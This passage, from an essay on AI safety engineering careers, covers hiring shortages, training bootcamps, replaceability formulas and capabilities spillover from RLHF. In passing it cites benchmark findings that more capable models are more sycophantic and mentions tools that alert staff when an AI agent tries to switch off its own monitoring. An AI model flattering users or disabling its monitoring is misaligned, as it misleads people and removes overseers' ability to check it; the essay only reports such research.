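80,000 Hours updated Olsson's guide in February 2022 with a link to Jones's post. The update noted the greater need for engineers and said that readers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. 80,000 Hours' career review *Software engineering*, published the same month, also said that moving into safety without machine-learning experience was easier than its advisers had thought. It suggested that programmers specialise in distributed systems, numerical systems or security, much the same areas Jones had listed.

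The review also argued that even a small gain in efficiency was worth a lot, because an experiment on a very large network could cost millions of dollars. In a summary on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours cited Chris Olah, who had said on its podcast that Anthropic's systems researcher could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. At an organisation that spends $20 million a year, a 10% gain is worth about $2 million, more than almost any engineer's salary. But Olah's estimate was for one specialist, and later hires in the same role would presumably find fewer savings.

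The experts that 80,000 Hours consulted expected engineering to remain a key bottleneck for many years. Jones was one of the 13 people 80,000 Hours thanked for discussions and comments, so its review is only partly independent support for his claim. 80,000 Hours also warned that probably only a small proportion of exceptional programmers would have a very large impact, and that engineers might accidentally speed up AI development in general.

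Jones's test changed as advisers repeated it. He had asked for a new feature or a fix to a "serious bug". In the software engineering review, a new feature or any bug fix was enough. 80,000 Hours' later guide to technical research required a "complex" new feature or a fix to a "very serious" bug. A reader could pass one version and fail another. Neither the review nor the guide included Jones's question about the future of AI.

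DeepMind set a different test. It would probably want to interview an applicant for a research engineering job who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests. This tests the ability to turn a paper into a working model and debug it, whereas Jones's test is about finding your way around a huge program that other people wrote. Someone who had retrained as Ziegler did would be well prepared for DeepMind's test, but an infrastructure engineer who had never trained a network might pass only Jones's. DeepMind also had jobs for software engineers, who needed experience with fast code and large shared codebases but not with machine learning.

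Ought, which was by then building a research assistant called Elicit, replied that AI safety also needed "great product builders", including web developers, designers and product managers. Ought wanted AI systems to answer hard questions through a series of smaller steps that people could inspect, and had just released a tool that recorded those steps. It needed back-end programmers to collect the record without getting in the user's way, and front-end developers to display it clearly, since it could be enormous and oddly shaped. Another job was to build software that would sit between Ought's programs and the models they called, and save every question and answer. With perhaps 100,000 of these examples, Ought could train a new model to replace the slow, expensive process that had produced them.

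None of this required much machine learning, so people who would have failed Jones's test could work on safety. How much their work helped depended on whether inspecting a model's reasoning step by step was a good way to make AI safer. Ought also admitted that adding features to please users was in tension with doing the research.

In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave reported that the field was short of both experienced researchers and research engineers. Most industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred more researchers, but they would rather hire a great research engineer than an average researcher. A 2022 safety course put an extract from Gleave's guide on the same reading list as Jones's post. The two mostly agree about great engineers, but Gleave doesn't suggest that an average engineer could expect an offer.

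### Bootcamps and courses

Three weeks before Jones's post, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* invited people interested in alignment to apply for a three-week machine learning bootcamp in January 2022. It offered about 20 places, with all expenses paid, and about 500 people applied. Redwood raised the number of places to 30 and told the people it rejected that many of them seemed very promising and competent.

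Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* reports that Redwood hired three of the 28 people who attended the first bootcamp and made an offer to a fourth, who chose a job outside alignment. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two-thirds of the attendees were students who could not yet take a job, so Redwood made offers to four of the nine or ten who could. That is a high rate, but Redwood had selected the attendees from a very large pool and then watched them work for three weeks.

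Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, on top of lectures and reading. Redwood expected them to be strong programmers already and to have about a year of university mathematics. Olsson had told people to read key papers and reimplement the main algorithms. Buck Shlegeris, who had moved from MIRI to Redwood and helped design the bootcamp, preferred a long series of small exercises, because students found out much sooner whether their code worked.

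Redwood planned about 40 places for a second round in August 2022. Others copied the format, and by early 2023 there had been bootcamps in Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week version of Redwood's curriculum for people who knew Python and basic linear algebra but no machine learning.

People who could not get a place had to study on their own. Several readers of Jones's post started an online group to work through Redwood's published outline. People consulted for one self-study guide, from seven organisations including Anthropic, Redwood and DeepMind, all said that a strong candidate could read a recent paper and implement it efficiently. A reader who hired engineers advised leaving the theory of AI safety until later, since new staff could pick it up at work more easily than programming.

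ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the longest-running of the courses and now runs in London. Its second round lasted six weeks in 2023 and covered neural networks, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and training at scale. Later rounds lasted four or five weeks and replaced training at scale with a week on testing language models. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to the course.

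### What happened to the people who trained

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day, so its figures show who had a job lined up by then.

| Round | Dates | Finished the course | Had a full-time safety job lined up | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | September–October 2024 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

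The 33 participants in the 2024 round were chosen from about 350 applicants, and ten had worked for more than four years as software engineers at top companies. Even so, only four had a full-time safety job at the end. In the 2026 round, all six people with jobs had agreed them before the course began, so those jobs can't be credited to ARENA. Two others were in hiring processes that arose from their time at the London office where the course takes place. Some of the rest will have found work later, which a survey on the last day would miss.

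Participants in 2026 thought they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the five-week course's material alone. One said the real benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. Competition also grew, from about 11 applicants per place in 2024 to 21 in 2026. The 2026 group was more academic than earlier ones, with 12 people who had or were doing a doctorate and only four with more than a year of professional software engineering.

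MATS trains researchers, so its results don't directly test demand for engineers, but it has followed its alumni for longer. In a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 49% of those who replied were working or interning on alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the others had found such work, the share of all alumni working or interning on alignment would be about 22%, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 49%. One person had been applying for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that they would add much. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

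### Objections from readers

Jones was recruiting, and his EA Forum post ended by asking readers to send great engineers they knew to Anthropic, although the LessWrong version named several groups. Attracting one more applicant takes a lab little effort, while the applicant may spend months preparing, so a recruiter has an incentive to make the shortage sound wider than it is. The other organisations that reported a shortage were mostly recruiting too. But Redwood later hired six people from its own bootcamp, which is better evidence of demand than an advert.

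Jones's list of places to apply originally included Cohere, a company that sells language models. A reader questioned whether Cohere worked on catastrophic risks at all, and a Cohere employee replied that its safety team was growing quickly and was short of technical people. Apollo, a safety organisation, has since replaced Cohere on the list.

Location ruled out many people. DeepMind's jobs were in London, with some work from home. Anthropic sponsored visas, but it wanted people in San Francisco. A reply on the EA Forum said that staff had to be there for at least a quarter of each month, and that this lost the company some talent. A reply on LessWrong said that the work had to be in person. Readers who wrote that they could not apply, or would struggle to, included an engineer in Ukraine and a parent who could only work part-time from home.

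Readers complained most often about the hiring standard. One self-taught web developer had spent four years trying to get into machine learning or AI safety. He felt that people in the field said there was an emergency, but also that only programmers in the top 1% who could live near San Francisco could help. Another reader commented five minutes after receiving a rejection from Anthropic for a research job.

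DeepMind, on the other hand, found that people often overestimated what it was looking for. Both complaints can be true, because applicants had so little information. An experienced engineer in Japan spent about 15 hours reading about safety organisations and ended with more questions than he started with. He could not tell what their engineers did day to day, or whether anyone needed his front-end skills.

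### How a shortage and a surplus can coexist

If safety labs had 50 engineering vacancies and received 1,000 applications, but only 30 applicants were good enough, they would fill 30 posts, leave 20 empty and reject 970 people. The labs would be short of engineers even though the jobs were very hard to get. Another 1,000 applicants of average ability would not fill any of the empty posts.

When a reader asked Jones how there could be a shortage when most of the people at effective altruism meetups seemed to be software engineers, he said that many did not know about the jobs, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" engineers with experience of numerical and distributed systems. The bootcamps could do little to supply such engineers, because they taught machine learning to people who could already program, and a three-week course cannot replace years of work on software that runs across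 hundreds of machines.

Engineers with those years of experience were often comfortable in their existing jobs. In the discussion of the 80,000 Hours review, a commenter who appears to have been a senior engineer and hiring manager at Google estimated that leaving a top technology company for two years and returning would cost about $2 million in lifetime earnings. According to the review, the big safety labs and many nonprofits offered pay that competed with that of technology firms, which would reduce the loss. But some very senior engineers earned more than $1 million a year, and another commenter thought that most employers in effective altruism would not pay that much, except perhaps for a few jobs in AI safety. Employers also wanted people who cared about safety, which further reduced the number of candidates.

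Labs sometimes turned away people who were good enough. A research engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team told the engineer in Japan that if 100 qualified people wanted to join a team, it could probably take only a handful a year "without imploding", because experienced staff had to train each one. The others, he wrote, would have to start an organisation, work independently or look for another team. Senior researchers also lacked the time to read applications. In the comments on DeepMind's 2022 advert, a team member who had fallen behind on applications apologised to an applicant who had heard nothing.

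Rejected applicants rarely knew whether their skills were too weak or the team had no room. Those with weak skills could spend another year building large systems and reapply, but more study would not help those who were already good enough until the team had more people to supervise them.

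## Replaceability: what one more engineer or scientist changes

An engineer who wins a safety job over hundreds of other applicants may wonder whether taking it makes any difference, since the lab could have hired someone else. Replaceability was one of the main ideas in 80,000 Hours' early advice, and the organisation later apologised for how it had sometimes presented the concept.

### How the advice changed

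80,000 Hours' early post *Just what is making a difference* asks readers to imagine that, after a car crash, they push the paramedics aside and give their own mother first aid. She survives with a damaged spine, but the paramedics would have saved her without lasting harm. The good you do directly can therefore be very different from the difference you make. Jobs that people think of as ethical are competitive, so the runner-up would probably do almost as well. The post concludes that, for most people, the difference made by taking such a job is "almost zero".

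The replaceability argument favoured earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would probably have kept the money. Some people also used the argument to excuse harmful jobs, on the grounds that someone else would do the harm anyway. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, accepted that people should ask what would have happened otherwise, but called the argument "highly suspect". Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments that the organisation had never said that someone in a harmful job did no net harm.

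In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes presented people's direct impact as close to zero and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It gave three reasons why a hire might matter more than the simple replaceability argument implied: the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate might be much better than the next one, and the person who would otherwise have been hired could do good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised and worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own.

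By 2020 Todd thought replaceability was usually a minor consideration. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discusses how to estimate it, and Todd guesses that it might halve a person's impact. He thought people were usually uncertain by much more than a factor of two about how good an organisation was or how well they would fit there, so 80,000 Hours did not emphasise replaceability much when helping people compare jobs.

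Some people still interpret replaceability in the simple way despite these corrections. A coach who works with people in effective altruism writes in *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness* that clients do, and blames it for much of their self-doubt and indecision.

### A formula

The counterfactual value of taking a job is the difference between how much good gets done if you take it and how much gets done if you don't. Let $v$ be the value of your work in the job, $w$ the value of the next candidate's work, and $p$ the chance that the post would stay empty without you. Then the value of taking the job is

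$$p \cdot v + (1-p)(v-w)$$

You add everything you do in a position if it would otherwise have stayed empty, but only the amount by which you are better than the next candidate if the employer would have hired them instead.

Suppose $v$ is 1 and $w$ is 0.8, so the next candidate would do 80% as much good. If there is a 50% chance that the post would stay empty, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If the chance is 5%, it gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.24. These numbers are illustrative.

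The gap between candidates matters most when the employer would otherwise almost certainly hire someone else. With $p$ at 5%, lowering $w$ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the result from 0.24 to about 0.53. With $p$ at 50%, the same change raises it only from 0.6 to 0.75. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that the best candidate could plausibly have twice the impact of the next one, so replaceability could at worst halve the value of the hire. But if the employer misjudged the candidates and the runner-up would have been better, $v - w$ is negative and taking the job can do harm.

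80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) gives one way to think about $p$. It uses economics to work out how many extra jobs are created when one more person joins an industry. The newcomer slightly lowers pay, so employers create some posts and some existing workers leave. Suppose that for every $1,000 fall in pay, employers create three posts and one worker leaves. One newcomer then lowers pay by $250, so on average employers create three-quarters of a post and a quarter of a worker leaves. If employers and workers respond equally strongly, one newcomer adds half a post. The figure is below half in industries such as banking, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere, and about zero where a regulator fixes the number of places.

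This analysis assumes a large market of similar workers, which does not describe a small team looking for rare skills. Such a team may use threshold hiring, which means taking everyone it can find above a certain standard. One more qualified person then adds nearly one whole job. According to the 2014 article, threshold hiring is likely to be rare in entry-level posts and more common later in a career.

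### What the displaced candidate does instead

The person who misses out on a job does not stop working. If $u$ is the value of what they do instead, the full result is

$$v - (1-p)(w-u)$$

With $v$ at 1, $w$ at 0.8 and $p$ at 5%, the result rises from 0.24 to about 0.72 if the displaced candidate finds other safety work worth 0.5. That candidate may displace someone from another job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that the chain can end with somebody taking a post that would otherwise have gone unfilled, so the field gains a worker even if the first employer gains very little.

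The chain can also end with somebody leaving the field. Koehler raised this with Todd by imagining a world with only a hundred opportunities to do great work. If someone took the last one, the person who would otherwise have had it would end up doing nothing especially useful. Todd agreed that people are more replaceable in that situation, although the displaced person could still earn money and donate some of it.

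People who share a goal can also do better by dividing up the jobs than by each trying to be irreplaceable. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) advises people to work where they have the greatest comparative advantage within their community. Suppose one candidate would produce 10 units of useful work as a scientist and 9 as an engineer, and another would produce 8 as a scientist and 4 as an engineer. Together they produce 17 units if the first takes the engineering job and the second takes the science job, but only 14 if they swap, even though the first is better at both jobs and best at science.

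None of these formulas includes what you would do if you turned the job down, so to choose between two jobs, you have to estimate the result for each and compare them.

### Three cases

The table applies the formulas to three jobs, again with invented numbers. Each row sets the full value of the new hire's work in that job to 1, so the rows do not show which job does the most good.

| Post | $p$ | $w$ | $u$ | Ignoring the displaced candidate | Including them |
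|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety team | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Large lab's safety team in 2026 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| General engineering post at a lab | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

OpenAI's safety team, which had about six people in 2018, is an example of the first case. Ziegler expected that without him the team would have been one engineer short for at least half a year, but he told Wiblin and Harris that this might change as it grew and attracted more applicants.

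If Ziegler had stayed for two years, and someone 80% as good would have replaced him after six months, he would have added half a year's work plus a fifth of the remaining year and a half. That is 0.8 of a year, or 40% of what he appeared to do. This estimate is probably too low, because the team was still growing and an engineer who arrived six months later would probably have been hired in addition to him, not in his place. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that an organisation in this position can take years to reach the size it wants, and that until then a good hire is hardly replaceable.

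A large lab's safety team in 2026 has many more people to choose from than the early team did. If it can supervise only one more person and its first choice turns it down, the same supervisor can take the runner-up. The result of hiring the first choice is therefore about 0.72 if the displaced runner-up finds useful work on another safety team, but 0.24 if the shortage of mentors keeps them out of the field. The early team's result depends less on where the runner-up goes, ranging from 0.60 to 0.85, because that team would often have had no runner-up to hire.

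The third case is an engineer who works on a lab's general models or products. A famous AI company can usually find another good programmer, and the candidate it turns away will probably take a job that has nothing to do with safety. An engineer who cares about safety therefore adds little by doing the job in the ordinary way, and more by using it to do something the next candidate would not. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a journalist who spends a tenth of their time on important subjects that others neglect.

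Ziegler and Olsson disagreed somewhat about how much an engineer outside the safety team could do. Ziegler thought that it helped to have more people at a lab who took safety seriously, but that working on safety directly was much more valuable. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that "simply standing nearby and caring" would achieve nothing in particular. She wanted people to have a plan, such as becoming an expert in how organisations make safe decisions and then getting into a position to influence them.

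The formula applies to harm as well. If a general engineering job does great damage, an engineer who is 90% replaceable is still responsible for a tenth of it. In 2015, 80,000 Hours also pointed out that most non-consequentialist moral theories do not excuse a harm just because someone else would otherwise have caused it.

### Are scientists harder to replace than engineers?

Ziegler thought that people who could contribute their own research agenda were probably even harder to replace than he was, and that the team would have room for them for a long time. If an engineer turns down a job, another can usually build much the same experiment, but a scientist hired in place of one with an unusual idea may pursue a different idea, and nobody may try the first one for years.

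A scientist who is hard to replace may still add little value. If their agenda is unpromising, $p$ may be close to 1 but $v$ is small. Someone else might also have the same idea a year later, in which case the scientist has only brought the result forward by a year. Many scientists have no agenda of their own, and one who spends their first year on a colleague's project is about as replaceable as an engineer on it.

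Scientists may also be harder to replace because they differ more in ability. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a spreadsheet simulation by Wiblin, who drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the best two. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. When it followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else, the gap widened as the pool grew. A larger pool contains more good substitutes, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, so if ability is log-normal, the person hired for a very competitive job is harder to replace than the person hired for a less competitive one.

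The simulation gives little evidence about which assumption suits which job. Wiblin had seen some evidence that output follows a normal distribution even among doctors. He suspected that output in academic research was more uneven, but warned that measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate the differences. Engineering may be uneven too. Anthropic's insistence on "great" engineers makes most sense if it thinks they achieve far more than good ones.

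Replaceability also depends on how many people the team is hiring. One organisation told Wiblin that it had struggled to choose between many similar candidates, but it was filling ten posts at once. In his log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If the tenth applicant turns the job down, the eleventh will do almost as well. But if the best applicant turns it down, the team has lost its best hire and gained only the eleventh, which is a large loss. A lab that hires engineers in batches can therefore replace the weakest of them much more easily than the strongest.

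One argument that engineers are hard to replace is that few of them want to work on safety. Todd made a similar argument about researchers to Koehler and colleagues. Labs had plenty of money, but he did not think money could make people care deeply about the problem, and he thought researchers who cared would choose more useful topics. This argument is weaker for engineers, who often work on topics that others have chosen. A skilled engineer with little interest in safety could still make a training run faster. Motivation matters more when engineers make their own research decisions, as Ziegler did, or when a lab has to persuade them to leave a better-paid job.

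Engineers also free up scientists' time. 80,000 Hours estimates that an assistant who saves a researcher 10% of their time has 10% as much impact as the researcher. By the same reasoning, an engineer who saves each of five scientists a fifth of their time adds the equivalent of one scientist. Ziegler did something like this for Christiano and Irving.

But freeing scientists' time makes an engineer more valuable without making them harder to replace. If the next engineer would have saved them 80% as much time, $w$ is still 80% of $v$. The argument was strong for Ziegler because the team had no research engineer before him. It is weaker for the twentieth engineer on a team, because the first 19 have taken over most of the work that scientists can easily hand off.

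Someone with a promising agenda of their own is probably harder to replace than a typical research engineer, but this is not true of scientists in general. For instance, an engineer with years of experience in distributed systems may be harder to replace than a scientist who has just finished a PhD. Olsson thought combinations of skills were especially hard to find, such as technical ability with good management, or debugging with an interest in policy.

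### How good the evidence is

The best evidence about $p$ would be how long posts stay open and what employers do when their first choice declines. Labs publish very little about either. Ziegler's figure of half a year is one new employee's guess, for one team, about something that didn't happen.

The number of applicants per place is easier to find, though mostly for training programmes. At ARENA it nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of writing about hiring up to April 2026, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, or more than 33 applicants per place. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such fellowships in 2026, so competition for the jobs that follow is likely to be strong too.

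These figures are a poor guide to replaceability. One person may apply to ten programmes and be counted at each. The number of applicants also doesn't show how many were good enough. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, even though they reject almost everyone who applies. An applicant who just meets the standard at one of these programmes displaces nobody, so $p$ is close to 1, whereas it is close to 0 at a programme that fills every place, even if the two have the same acceptance rate.

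Evidence about the gap between candidates comes mainly from outside the labs. Todd told Koehler and colleagues about a hiring round at Open Philanthropy in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. It gave about 12 people trials lasting several months and hired five, although it could easily have afforded more. Todd took this to mean that people who could quickly do the work well were still scarce. But the jobs were for research analysts, and he said he did not know why Open Philanthropy had stopped at five.

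In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, employers estimated that their first-choice hire was worth a median of $50,000 more than their second choice for junior roles, and $225,000 more for senior roles. The means were about twice as high because a few respondents gave very large figures. This fits the idea that senior people are harder to replace, but the survey covered only 25 attendees of a meeting for effective altruism leaders, plus seven other organisations. It did not compare engineers with scientists, and employers may overvalue the people they chose.

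Employers may also choose the wrong person. Wiblin simulated this by multiplying each imaginary applicant's ability by a random error, typically between 0.4 and 2.2, before the employer ranked them. As he had expected, this reduced the advantage of hiring the top-ranked applicant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. Someone who narrowly wins a post at a lab therefore can't be confident that they are better than the runner-up.

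In 2015, 80,000 Hours suggested that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An employer who wants a candidate to accept has a reason to exaggerate, so specific questions are more useful. A candidate with an offer could ask how long the post has been open, whether there is a runner-up the team would be happy to hire, and whether the team would otherwise leave the post empty.

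## Capabilities spillover: whether safety engineering speeds up AI itself

Capabilities spillover happens when safety work, or the people hired to do it, speed up general AI progress. Many people in the field think faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so they worry that a safety job can do harm as well as good. Some of what a safety team produces may help its employer build more powerful AI, and someone who is hard to replace adds more to everything the team produces, including that work.

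Spillover can happen in four ways:

- A safety method makes products better, which brings in more money for AI development.
- Software built for safety experiments also helps to train more capable models.
- People hired for safety move to teams that work on capabilities.
- A respected safety team improves its employer's reputation and helps it recruit.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

The most disputed case is RLHF. OpenAI's safety team developed it for language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published that month, Christiano (2023) defended his part in the work.

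Christiano argued that researchers can't do much about harder problems until they have built a basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward learned from expensive human judgements. He thought a safety field that avoided engineering would be bad at putting its later ideas into practice.

He did not think RLHF had mattered much to the industry's profits. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also thought that holding back could backfire, because companies that spend less on training now can increase their spending faster later, when the models are more dangerous.

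Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought other things mattered more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations, anyone could easily use it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020.

Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. But OpenAI may also have pretrained the two models on different text, which would make the comparison unreliable.

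Habryka's example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. He thought it behaved too badly to succeed as a product, and he believed, based on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself far more than other models trained without RLHF. OpenAI's summarisation experiments are better evidence for Habryka's view, since the RLHF model did better than a much larger model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, and ChatGPT may have become popular for reasons other than RLHF.

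The two men's disagreement was smaller than it had sounded once they put numbers on it. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had raised investment in AI by about $10 billion, or 2–5% of a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money went to companies aiming directly at AGI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought AGI forward by a few days.

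Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety benefits would have come anyway too, and Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that an earlier start on RLHF meant an earlier start on whatever came next. This is a fair answer, but the harm also came sooner, so his defence depends on the head start having been worth more to safety than to the industry. He admitted that it had been worth less than he expected. The follow-up methods he had in mind did not work well on GPT-3. He had underestimated the scale they needed by a factor of about 100, so he could have worked on something else and waited.

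Scientists probably contribute more than engineers to capabilities spillover, because they choose the method. Christiano and Irving decided to apply preference learning to language, and they would have done so even if an engineer had turned down a job on their team. But a company can't sell a method until it works reliably, and making this one reliable took engineers. According to Christiano, the team polished its summarisation work until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members then began applying it there.

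### Telling safety progress from general progress

Christiano did not think that every improvement to RLHF counted as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish such progress from gains in general capability by examining whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) mostly reflect its general capability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and exam questions. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and put them in a table $B$ with one row per model. A technique called principal component analysis then gave them $PC_1$, the set of weights on the tests that best separates the models. Each model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its results:

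$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. For example, if two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the middle two, each of those two models is one place out. The squared differences in rank then add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 80%.

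| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
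| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. That half included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure roughly what RLHF trains a model to do. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its better scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

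The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration that also rewards a model for getting more answers right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show what any particular safety method does. An engineer might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two usually go together. Work on resistance to attacks, which has a low correlation with capabilities, could still speed up AI if it produces training software that the whole company uses. The correlations are more useful for choosing which safety problem to work on. More capable models were more sycophantic,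 for example, so companies are unlikely to solve sycophancy just by making models bigger. But the models all date from 2024 or earlier, so some of the correlations may have changed.

More recently, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed classifying the work itself in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the computing power that AI companies use to improve capabilities, so they need a definition that companies can't get around by renaming projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they exempt narrow safety work so that it can continue. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They largely ignore anything that uses little computing power, so a small experiment on a finished model matters much less than a large training run, whichever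 team runs it. They warn that the boundary is too fuzzy for their definition to show whether a given project improves capabilities.

### Shared software and the sources of recent progress

In the comments on his post, Christiano said that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models, and that this was a bigger argument against his group's work than the development of RLHF. This criticism applies more to engineering than to science. For the 2019 experiments, the team had to build a lot of software for working with large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

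The amount of spillover depends on the software. A tool that alerts staff when an AI agent tries to switch off its own monitoring does little to make the agent more capable. A program that runs reinforcement learning across hundreds of processors works just as well for rewarding correct code as for rewarding harmless answers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of unsigned answers about jobs that advance capabilities, one expert said the work most likely to bring AGI closer was work that makes large models cheaper to train, including better model designs, better training algorithms, lower-precision arithmetic and improved hardware. Labs hire engineers with experience of distributed and numerical systems to do much of this work. A safety team may want the same improvements, because cheaper training runs let it do more experiments.

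80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) described making models bigger as the main way of speeding up AI, and work done after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to contribute directly. That would have reassured engineers who work on RLHF, but evidence since then suggests that such work does speed up AI.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, who can see data that outsiders can't, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. Another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and said people often overestimated the figure, the Chinese technology outlet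 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). From outside the company, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model of the same ability.

Some of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that safety engineers learned to do early. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the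 other. Kaplan writes that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. An engineer who makes that stage more efficient in order to make models harmless may well also make them better at science and coding.

So an engineer can no longer assume that work on fine-tuning won't speed up AI. But Kaplan's claim doesn't show that safety teams produced the gains, or that engineers contributed more to them than scientists did. He also still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

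Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a hint about who produces such gains. They trained small models, pairing each year's public training data from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public methods. Better data cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Collecting, extracting and filtering text is largely engineering, though someone has to judge which text is worth keeping. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 44 over six years, or less than a doubling each year, which is far below Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the labs' unpublished methods, and their largest runs used about 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3, so most of the progress inside labs may have come from other sources.

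### People who change teams

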